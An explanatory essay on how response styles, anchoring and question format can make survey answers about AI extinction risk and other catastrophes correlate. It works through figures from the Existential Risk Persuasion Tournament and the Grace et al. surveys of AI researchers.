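# Response styles and common method variance in surveys of AI risk forecasts

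## How survey answers can correlate without a shared belief

Common method variance is variation that answers share because researchers collected them in the same way, not because of what the answers are about. One of its main sources in questionnaires is response style, a person's habit of answering in a certain way regardless of the question. Some people agree with nearly any statement, some keep to the middle of every scale, and others choose the ends. Psychologists have studied these habits since at least the 1940s, mostly in personality tests and attitude surveys.

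People who give a high answer to one question about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to give high answers to others. Some of this pattern may come from habits in how people answer surveys, though commentators often attribute it to a shared worldview or to people reasoning from one belief to the next. No published study appears to have measured how much comes from habit, so the argument has to rest on wording experiments, research in other fields and arithmetic.

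### Two answers from one person

One hypothetical survey respondent expects human-level AI (roughly, machines that can do what human workers do) in 2035 and puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 20%. Another says 2070 and 1%. Real surveys collect such pairs of answers. Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about both subjects in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of their extinction question, which also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", drew 1,321 answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for a study of a Harvard audience. Because the mean is so far above the median, a minority must have given much higher numbers than the rest. It is unclear what else those respondents have in common.

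A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of answers move together across a group of people. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a high answer to one question does not help predict whether the answer to the other will be high or low. At 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above the average on the first question (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) are, on average, about half a standard deviation above it on the second. Correlation does not depend on the general level of the answers. If every respondent overstated the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, the average would be wrong but *r* would not change. So a habit of answering can create correlation only if people differ in how strongly they have it.

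Below, a positive correlation between the two answers means that people who expect human-level AI sooner also see more danger, even though an earlier date is a lower number.

### Disposition, inference or habit

The two answers may come from a common disposition. Someone who thinks of technology as powerful and hard to control will tend to expect AI early and to expect it to go badly, without inferring one from the other. Social circles can also produce a correlation. In April 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, polled its staff and got 23 responses. The median estimate of extinction risk from AI getting out of control was 70%, and most of those who gave a date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, close in meaning to human-level AI) chose 2030 or 2035. A reader objected that the founder's own estimate was around 90% and that he had started the company expecting short timelines, so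 its staff would probably give such answers whatever the truth was. If their answers were pooled with those of staff at a firm whose founder holds the opposite views, a strong correlation would appear even if nobody at either firm had based their risk estimate on when they expected AGI.

People may also infer one answer from the other. The forecaster Eli Lifland, posting on the forum LessWrong as elifland, did this explicitly. He put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, then subtracted five points for each later period, down to 45% if it arrived after 2060. He reasoned that later arrival gives people more time to do technical safety work and build up the field, and probably brings more warning shots. He also thought that in some worlds timing hardly matters, because the technical problem turns out to be easy.

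Lifland's numbers suggest roughly how much correlation inference could produce. Suppose everyone in a population is certain of some date, the dates are spread in the proportions he thought likely, and everyone reasons as he does. Differences over timing alone would then give the risk answers a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the risk answers really had a standard deviation of 25 points, a figure chosen for illustration, the correlation between timing and risk would be about 0.2. That is modest, but other people's risk estimates may depend far more on timing than his did.

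How one person reasons from timelines to risk may also differ from how the two correlate across people. A commenter under Lifland's post, who expected AGI soon, said that fully adopting another forecaster's later timelines would bring their own estimate of doom below 50%. Supposing only that AGI arrived in twenty years did not have the same effect, because the commenter partly associated a late arrival with strange histories, such as a frightening accident, a long ban and then a rogue state building AGI anyway, and those seemed more dangerous.

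The third possibility is that each person answers different questions in the same style. Suppose one person never gives a probability below 10% because smaller numbers feel like false precision, while another will write 0.1%. If a survey asks both about several dangers, the first will look consistently more worried, even if the two hold much the same views. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) calls the shared method a "rival explanation" for a correlation, and here it is an alternative to disposition and inference.

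Respondents to Conjecture's poll set their dates with a tool from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose community forecast was then 2031, and Conjecture thought this figure had probably anchored them. An anchor that pulls everyone equally towards 2031 narrows the spread of dates but doesn't create a correlation between answers. Anchoring could create a correlation if some people habitually follow whatever number they are shown, on every question, and others don't.

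### The terms and where they come from

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, trace the suspicion that ratings can correlate more strongly than the traits being rated to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. In 1920, he thought it unreasonable that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices should correlate at 0.63. In 1946, Lee Cronbach called the general problem a "response set". Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* explains that Cronbach meant a habit or temporary disposition that leads a person to answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. In 1958, Messick and Douglas Jackson proposed the term "response style" for the lasting kind, which persists across tests.

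Campbell and Fiske argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. A high correlation between two tests might therefore come from similar traits or from a shared method. To tell which, a researcher needs to measure several traits by several methods, an approach called the multitrait–multimethod design. In one of their examples, which used 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. This contrast makes their argument look somewhat stronger than it is, since the word-association test was so unreliable that it could hardly have correlated with anything.

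They also cautioned that a response pattern one researcher treats as a method effect may be what another wants to measure. This applies directly to forecasts of catastrophe, because a person who gives high probabilities to every disaster may habitually choose high numbers, or may believe that the world is dangerous.

The current vocabulary owes much to the 2003 review by Podsakoff and his co-authors, written for researchers who study behaviour at work. Marsh and colleagues have recently extended Campbell and Fiske's framework, and *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing dispute over whether this bias is serious or exaggerated.

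Acquiescence is the tendency to agree, or to say yes or true, regardless of content. A habitual agreer will endorse both "AI will match human workers within twenty years" and "AI could cause human extinction". According to Messick, acquiescence operates mainly when people lack knowledge or certainty. People have little of either about the long-term future of AI, although Messick's evidence came from school examinations and personality questionnaires. A question that asks for a percentage contains no statement to agree with, so acquiescence would have to take some other form there.

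Extreme responding is the tendency to use the ends of a scale. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists it as weakening the correlations between answers, and lists acquiescence and the opposite habit of keeping to the middle as strengthening them. Those are general expectations for rating scales. Probabilities of disaster differ because most honest answers lie near one end. People who avoid that end raise all their answers, and people who are comfortable there lower all of theirs, so differences in this habit could make answers about every danger correlate with each other.

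A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts of human-level performance had moved 13 to 48 years earlier in the fourteen months since their previous survey, depending on how they phrased the question. Framing may also have contributed to the gap between the Harvard audience's mean risk estimate of 50.5% and the AI researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection is the obvious explanation, but the paper reporting the result lists the use of answer bins instead of free numbers as another possible one. If everybody sees the same wording, a framing effect mostly shifts the average. It produces a correlation between answers when wording sways some people more than others, or when an analyst pools respondents who saw different versions and one version raised both answers.

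### The arithmetic of a shared method

How much correlation could a shared habit add? Charles Lance sets out the standard formula in a panel discussion, Brannick, Chan and colleagues (2010), *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* He treats each answer as a mixture of the thing the researcher wants to measure (the trait, which here means a belief), the method of measurement, and random error. For two answers *x* and *y* collected by the same method, with everything on a standard scale:

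*observed r = (trait loading of x × trait loading of y × true correlation) + (method loading of x × method loading of y)*

A loading measures how strongly a trait or a method affects an answer, and its square is the share of the variation in that answer that the trait or method accounts for. In a made-up example, belief has a loading of 0.8 on both answers and a shared habit has a loading of 0.4. Belief then accounts for 64% of the variation in each answer and habit for 16%. The other 20% is noise, such as a misread question or a number picked in haste.

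If the two beliefs are uncorrelated, the first term is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the survey shows a correlation of 0.16 where none exists. If the true correlation is 0.5, the first term becomes 0.32, the second is still 0.16, and the observed correlation is 0.48. This happens to be close to the true value because unreliable measurement lowers the correlation by 0.18 and the shared method raises it by 0.16. With these loadings, the two effects cancel at a true correlation of about 0.44. The survey overstates correlations below that value and understates those above it.

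Both outcomes occur in real data from other fields. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a consumer study by Baumgartner and Steenkamp in which health consciousness and ethnocentrism correlated at 0.28, though no obvious theory links them. After correction for response styles, the correlation was 0.02. Lance cites work with a colleague on ratings of life satisfaction, in which answers in the same format had an average correlation of 0.30. The estimated correlation between the underlying satisfactions, with the effects of method and noise removed, was 0.29. He says that the match may be a coincidence and that nobody knows how often method effects and noise cancel out in this way.

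The formula holds only if habit and belief are unrelated. If people who fear AI also tend to choose the ends of scales, the sum gains extra terms, and correcting for response style may remove some real belief along with the habit. Paul Spector, another member of the panel, has a more basic objection to method variance, which he calls an "urban legend". He argues that if a method by itself drove answers, everything on a questionnaire would correlate with everything else, and often it does not. Spector accepts that biases exist, but ties each one to a particular combination of method and subject. This seems right as advice, since a reluctance to write down very small probabilities is a more useful possible source of bias to consider than "self-report", which is too vague. His argument from missing correlations is weaker, because Campbell and Fiske had already pointed out that a correlation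 can be zero when traits and methods have opposite effects.

A tendency to give large numbers could easily make answers in AI surveys correlate without a shared belief. Respondents with this tendency would give a high probability of extinction and a late year for human-level AI. They would look like people who expect AI late and fear it, which would make any real link between early dates and high risk look weaker. If the survey instead asked for the probability of human-level AI by 2040, the same tendency would raise both answers and exaggerate the link. It is an open question whether anyone's tendency to give large numbers carries over from percentages to years, but the direction of the bias would depend on the answer format.

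Podsakoff and his co-authors handle such cases, in their 2003 review, by multiplying the second term of the formula by the correlation between the two methods. That correlation is 1 for an identical method, 0 for unrelated methods, and −1 for a habit that pushes the two answers in exactly opposite directions. With the same invented loadings as before, the observed correlations come out like this:

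| True correlation | Same method | Unrelated methods | Opposed methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Three of the positive results are 0.16, although their true correlations are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. In the second row, opposed methods completely hide a real correlation. Knowing that respondents have answering habits is therefore not enough to determine whether a particular correlation is real. To attribute a correlation to these habits, a critic has to say which habit is involved, how strongly it affects each answer, and in which direction.

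## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: correlated forecasts of different dangers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, asked 169 people how likely various dangers were to devastate humanity by 2100. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the answers as "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher figures for AI also gave higher figures, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The announcement gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't separate the two kinds of participant, which makes the finding harder to interpret.

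### How the tournament worked

The tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or general long-run risk. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

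Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and teammates voted on who should win cash prizes for the most useful explanations.

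For short-run questions, the institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so for the long-run dangers participants gave an unpaid personal forecast and also predicted, for money, what superforecasters and experts would say. The headline figures are the unpaid forecasts, and response styles can affect a forecast more when no reward depends on it.

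In the tournament's headline results, experts put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Team discussion might have made answers correlate, if a persuasive pessimist moved teammates on every question at once. This effect was probably small. Over the tournament, experts' forecasts of human extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% and superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, and Karger describes persuasion overall as having little net effect. An analyst could exclude the influence of discussion by using the private first-stage answers.

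### How far apart the forecasters were

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converted the individual forecasts to annual risks. The table shows these converted back to risks over the whole period from 2023 to 2100. The medians and percentiles exclude answers of exactly zero.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
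| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1.0% | 37% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 140,000 | 0.10% | 4.0% | 10 of 161 (6.2%) |
| Non-human causes | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1.0% | 9 of 159 (5.7%) |
| Any cause | 1 in 100,000 | 2.2% | 49% | 5 of 157 (3.2%) |

The row for non-human causes, such as asteroids and solar flares, offers the most suggestive evidence about answering habits. Geology and astronomy supply at least rough base rates for these hazards, and opinions about technology or government have little bearing on them. Yet one forecaster in twenty gave a figure of 1% or more, and another one in twenty gave less than one in six million. They seem unlikely to have disagreed this much about the hazards themselves, so some of the spread probably comes from how people handle very small numbers.

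Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI, eight of the ten for nuclear war and all five for extinction from any cause. An answer of 0% is a clear use of the end of the scale. Grilo supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low", which seems right, since good forecasters know that almost nothing has a probability of zero. Apart from any habit of choosing the end of the scale, consistency would also make the zeros occur together, because anyone who puts extinction from any cause at zero must also put extinction from each particular cause at zero.

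The scale of measurement affects how much any of this changes a correlation. In percentages, 0% and 0.1% are almost the same answer, and the few people who said 40% or 60% largely determine the correlation. Many analysts would prefer log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), where *p* is the probability. On that scale 50% is 0, 1% is about −4.6 and one in a million is about −13.8, so differences among tiny probabilities also affect the correlation. A forecast of 0% becomes minus infinity, so the analyst has to drop it or replace it with an arbitrary number.

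### Two groups with different averages

Experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for both AI and nuclear war risk, so pooling the two groups would produce some correlation between the AI and nuclear war forecasts even if they were unrelated within each group.

A rough calculation suggests that this effect is small. With natural logarithms, the median AI expert stood about 2.1 units of log-odds above the median superforecaster on AI extinction (3% against 0.38%). The median nuclear expert stood about 2.0 units above on nuclear extinction (0.5% against 0.07%). If the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, Grilo's percentiles imply standard deviations of about 4.1 for AI and 2.6 for nuclear war. The correlation that comes from pooling alone is then:

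*(share of experts × share of superforecasters × gap on AI × gap on nuclear war) / (standard deviation for AI × standard deviation for nuclear war)*

With two groups of about equal size, the difference between them contributes 0.25 × 2.1 × 2.0 / (4.1 × 2.6), or roughly 0.1, to the overall correlation. This estimate assumes that all the experts differed from the superforecasters as much as the specialists in each danger did. Even so, if the overall correlation is in fact "high", most of it must come from correlation within the groups.

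Other differences among the members of each group could still produce a correlation. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the full report that a commenter quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. Many people in that movement regard catastrophic risk as a priority, so experts inside and outside it might form two clusters, one with higher forecasts than the other across different dangers. This could hardly explain a correlation among superforecasters, few of whom had attended a meetup.

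### Pessimism and real links between dangers

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger favors the explanation that people hold an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone who thinks governments coordinate badly in a crisis has a reason to worry about nuclear war, pandemics and AI alike. Karger concedes that some participants may be far too pessimistic and others far too optimistic, and thinks it is impossible to distinguish this from the risks really being correlated.

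The dangers may also be causally linked. Better AI could help someone build a biological weapon or destabilise a nuclear standoff, so a forecaster who expects rapid progress in AI should raise their estimates of several dangers. There is some evidence that forecasters reason like this. In a follow-up study, the participants most concerned about AI named a war between major powers by 2030 as one of the events that would most change their estimate of AI risk. Karger suggests that they expected such a war to speed up investment in AI.

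Causal links explain some pairs of dangers much better than others. They don't explain why a person who fears AI would also give a high figure for asteroids. A belief that civilisation is fragile explains this slightly better, since a fragile civilisation would recover less well from an impact, but that belief should also affect forecasts for asteroids less than forecasts for war. A habit of giving high or low figures would affect forecasts for asteroids as much as those for other dangers.

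### Stretching the log-odds

One way to model extreme responding in probabilities is to assume that each person multiplies the log-odds they believe by a personal factor before answering. A factor above 1 pushes answers towards 0% or 100%, and a factor below 1 pulls them towards 50%.

Suppose everyone believes that one danger has log-odds of −3 (4.7%) and another has log-odds of −5 (0.67%). A cautious respondent who multiplies these log-odds by 0.7 gets −2.1 and −3.5, and writes 10.9% and 2.9%. A bold respondent who multiplies them by 1.3 gets −3.9 and −6.5, and writes 2.0% and 0.15%. The cautious respondent therefore looks more worried about both dangers than the bold one. Across a population with these same beliefs but different factors, the reported log-odds for the two dangers would correlate perfectly.

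The effect reverses for an event that people think is more likely than not. If everyone believes that some technology has an 88% chance of arriving by 2100 (log-odds of +2), the cautious respondent writes 80% and the bold one writes 93%. The cautious respondent, who gave the higher numbers for disaster, therefore gives the lower number for the technology. This allows a test, because a general belief that AI is powerful and dangerous should raise the answers to both kinds of question, while stretching should raise one and lower the other.

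Real forecasters also differ in their beliefs, which dilutes the effect. If people's factors are unrelated to their beliefs and average 1, stretching adds this much to the correlation between two answers:

*(variance of the factor × average log-odds of x × average log-odds of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)*

The tournament's median log-odds were about −4.6 for AI extinction and −6.9 for nuclear extinction. If the stretching factor has a standard deviation of 0.3, which would make the two respondents above ordinary, stretching would add about 0.27 to the correlation, enough to turn a weak correlation into a moderate one. The 0.3 is invented, but the observed spread of forecasts limits how large it can be. At about 0.38, stretching would account for all the disagreement about nuclear war, which would mean that respondents had no real differences of opinion about it.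 Even then, stretching would add only about 0.43 to the correlation. That ceiling is somewhat too low because forecasts of zero were dropped, and there were more of them for nuclear war than for AI.

Stretching also explains the spread of the forecasts poorly. Multiplying log-odds moves an answer further the further it starts from 50%, so stretching alone would make people disagree more about nuclear extinction, the less likely event, than about AI extinction. They disagreed much more about AI, so something about AI in particular divided them.

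Stretching matters only if a person's factor carries over from question to question. Research on rating scales gives some evidence that it does. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) measured extreme responding across questions on many unrelated subjects, so that a strong opinion on one subject wouldn't be mistaken for a response style. Weijters and colleagues (2010) surveyed the same people twice, a year apart and with different questions, and found that much of each person's response style persisted. Both studies used agreement scales, so they don't show whether people who tick "strongly agree" also tend to write 0.01% instead of 1%. The findings also may not apply to superforecasters, who have had far more practice with probabilities than ordinary survey respondents.

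### Checking the habit against other forecasts

If experts and superforecasters held the same beliefs and differed only in how extreme their stated probabilities were, the ratio of the experts' log-odds to the superforecasters' would be the same on every question. We can check this against the figures Karger gives in the interview. All of them cover the period to 2100, and the expert figures for particular dangers come from specialists in those dangers. The last row uses the midpoint of the superforecasters' range of 2% to 3%.

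| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 0.60 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 0.62 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% | 0.51 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.73 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1.00 |
| World economic growth above 15% in a year | 2.5% | 25% | 0.30 |

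The first two rows fit the stretching account almost perfectly. Experts' forecasts are six times as high as superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice as high for catastrophe, and a single factor of 0.60 reproduces both gaps. A reader who saw only those rows could reasonably conclude that the two groups held the same beliefs but reported them differently.

The last two rows don't fit this explanation. With a factor of 0.60, experts should have put extinction from non-human causes at about 0.23%, nearly sixty times what they gave. Karger similarly concludes from the agreement on this question that experts do not simply give higher numbers for everything. On explosive economic growth, the groups were much further apart than stretching allows. Style may matter only when people have to make a number up, which could explain the extinction result, since forecasters had base rates to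 start from. It would not explain the growth result, because nobody had a base rate for the AI era. AI experts seem to have had a different view of what AI would do to the economy.

Even if the groups did not differ in response style, individuals within them could. The short-run questions offer some evidence on this. The organisers ranked participants by their estimates of AI risk and compared the top and bottom thirds on 45 shorter-run indicators, including measures of AI progress. The typical forecasts of the two thirds were surprisingly similar. If some people gave high numbers for everything, the most worried third should have given higher forecasts here too.

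That counts against a habit that affects every answer, but it is weaker evidence against stretching. Some of the short-run questions asked for quantities, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and a quantity has no log-odds to stretch. The short-run questions also carried bonuses for accuracy, which the headline long-run forecasts did not. Forecasters might therefore have taken more care over the answers that would be scored in two years, and relied more on habit for the long-run forecasts, which nobody would ever score.

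Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a related explanation based on motivated reasoning rather than response style. They found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when an embarrassing result is less likely. The same proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They may have done so because they avoid tiny numbers, a habit that would affect their guesses about others as well as their own estimates. It is at least as plausible that they assumed others think as they do.

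Accuracy does not distinguish between the explanations either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 questions that had since resolved and found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. If high estimates had come mainly from careless participants, those participants should have scored worse on the resolved questions. But forecasters can stretch their estimates moderately without becoming much less accurate, so the result does not rule out stretching.

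The follow-up study comes closer to testing the reversed sign. The institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. If the two sides shared the same beliefs, the sceptics' factor would have to be more than six times as large to produce this gap. Both sides also forecast whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The concerned group said 88%. With a factor that large, the sceptics should have said about 99.9996%, but they said 90%.

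The two-point difference is in the direction that stretching implies, but it is too small to be meaningful between medians of eleven people. The organisers had also recruited sceptics who had given very low forecasts in the tournament, so the sceptical group should have included extreme responders if there were many. Over a thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%, whereas stretching would have put the sceptics near 7%. Karger thinks much of the disagreement is about when AI becomes dangerous, and these numbers support that explanation far better than a difference in response style.

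This test would not detect a reluctance to write very small numbers if the same people had no trouble writing 90% or 99%, because no sign would flip. The most useful way to detect it is to correlate forecasts of extinction from non-human causes with forecasts of extinction from AI, separately for experts and superforecasters, using the tournament's existing data. A strong correlation would be hard to explain by views about technology, and would suggest that a good part of the correlation between AI and the other dangers comes from this reluctance.

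## The same extinction question asked in percentages and in odds

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, most of them from the UK and the US, according to Williams. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When the institute asked the same people for odds instead of percentages, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

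The answers had shrunk by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. By comparison, the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of AI extinction that differed by a factor of about eight. A change in question format that affects answers this much might also make them correlate, but only if it changes some people's answers more than others'.

### What changed between the two surveys

The first survey asked for percentages. In the second, respondents read a list of ten events with known probabilities and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that the institute thought comparisons might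 help.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which change lowered the answers. Asking people the same question again may also have had an effect, since it suggests that something was wrong with their first answer.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One blamed the format, arguing that people mostly see percentages used for moderately likely events, such as election results, and odds used for lotteries, so "0.1%" feels like a low estimate and "1 in 1,000" like a high one, although they are the same number. Another suspected the examples and proposed a replication that would swap which examples went with which format. One group would see the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning, 0.00001% for the presidency). The other would answer in odds after seeing much more likely events, such as a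 die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100).

| Examples shown | Answer in percentages | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| None | First survey: 2% for AI | |
| Fairly likely events | | Proposed |
| Including very rare events | Proposed | Second survey: 1 in 30 million for AI |

If the examples caused the drop, the proposed percentage group should give tiny answers and the proposed odds group should not. If the format caused it, the reverse should happen. If both contributed, a survey would have to use all six cells, with different people randomly assigned to each, to measure how much each factor mattered. Random assignment would also remove the effect of asking twice.

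In a smaller variation, the institute surveyed the public again with the lowest-probability examples removed, and Karger reports that several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. He can't tell whether they were badly miscalibrated or just wanted to say the risk was very low. Either way, the examples clearly influenced some of the answers. The effect of the odds format alone is still unknown.

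### Scales and examples as anchors

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they happen to have seen. The range of an answer scale can have a similar effect. In a 1985 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and 16% of them reported more than two and a half hours. Another group's options ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours", and 38% of them reported more than two and a half hours. Schwarz proposed that people take the middle of a scale to represent ordinary behaviour and place themselves in relation to it.

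The smallest whole-number percentage above zero is 1%, so a person who wants to express a tiny risk has few obvious choices. To fix this, medical researcher Steven Woloshin and colleagues devised a scale in 2000 that magnifies the range from 0% to 1%. This makes 0.01% as easy to mark as 10%. It may also suggest to respondents that sensible answers lie below 1%, much as a list of rare events does.

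Examples can raise answers as well as lower them. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure of 1 in 300,000 for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the true figure was around 1 in 50,000, so the example helped in this case. He doesn't know whether examples help on average.

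Other research is mixed on how much wording matters for rare events. In two experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. They seemed to take the claim of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match too. That fits the idea that "1 in 1,000" sounds more threatening than "0.1%" because readers picture the one. But in the weather experiments reviewed in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), the choice between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the forecast suited the decision people had to make. Those participants were reading other people's forecasts, which is probably easier than estimating the chance of human extinction.

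Researchers can compare the accuracy of different formats on rare events whose probability they roughly know, which they can't do with extinction. Karger suggests asking about deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 he described a large experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up because the experiment had only a few hundred participants so far.

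### Equal and unequal shifts

A format that made everybody's answers exactly 100,000 times smaller would leave the correlations between them unchanged, but a format that moved people by different amounts would change them. Suppose answers are measured in powers of ten, so that going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is a move of one. People's beliefs about two dangers are unrelated, and beliefs about each have a standard deviation of 1. Each person also has a susceptibility to the format, which shifts both of their answers by the same amount. Susceptibility is unrelated to belief and also has a standard deviation of 1. Each answer then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, of which the two answers share 1, so their correlation is 1/2 = 0.5.

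More generally, if *B* is the standard deviation of beliefs and *S* is that of susceptibility:

*observed r = (true correlation × B² + S²) / (B² + S²)*

With *B* fixed at 1, this gives:

| Standard deviation of susceptibility | Observed *r* if beliefs are unrelated | Observed *r* if beliefs correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

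These numbers are invented, but the disagreement they assume is no greater than in real forecasts. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.4 powers of ten. The percentiles Grilo calculated for the tournament imply about 1.7 for AI extinction and 1.5 for extinction from non-human causes. Nobody knows how much of that spread comes from susceptibility to the format.

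Anchoring could plausibly produce susceptibility of this size. Suppose each answer is a compromise between a person's own view and the examples, and the examples lie five powers of ten below what people would otherwise say. If the weight people give the examples has a standard deviation of 0.2, the resulting shifts in their answers will have a standard deviation of about 5 × 0.2 = 1 power of ten. Anchoring also reduces the weight of each person's own view. If the examples make up half of the typical answer, the correlation between answers about unrelated beliefs rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.8.

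A small minority of respondents could have much the same effect. If one respondent in ten gives answers six powers of ten lower on both questions and the rest don't change theirs, two unrelated beliefs will correlate at about 0.76, although the median falls by only about a quarter. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found such a minority when they reanalysed experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path that led to it. A small subset of participants who gave extremely low judgments accounted for much of the effect. In an extinction survey, people who choose the lowest number on the list for every danger would look like consistent optimists.

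A large drop in the median is poor evidence of a large effect on correlations, and such an effect can occur even when the median is stable. In the institute's survey, the median fell by 5.8 powers of ten for AI and 5.9 for all causes. The drops could be this similar because each person's shift carried over from one question to the other, but consistent answers would produce much of the similarity anyway, since AI can't be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together. The institute could learn more by checking whether the same people's answers fell furthest for two unrelated dangers.

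All of this applies to correlations between logarithms of probabilities. If an analyst correlated the answers in the 0.5 example as plain percentages, the expected correlation would be only about 0.005.

### Would experts and practised forecasters move less?

A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A reader agreed, but noted that the public's estimates had dropped by a factor of a million, so a smaller effect could still change the risk estimates enormously, for example by lowering superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000.

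Some evidence suggests that people with settled views change their estimates less readily, though it comes from a study of persuasion rather than of question format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's estimates of AI risk before and after the event. Among people with little prior familiarity with the topic, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

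The case for superforecasters is weaker than it looks, because they earned their reputation on a different kind of question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers of the 2011–2015 tournament deliberately chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. They also used the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes between tiny probabilities because it is based on squared error. In the version that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), a forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens scores 1.96, and one who gives it one in a million scores 2.00. A logarithmic score would give them −4.6 and −13.8.

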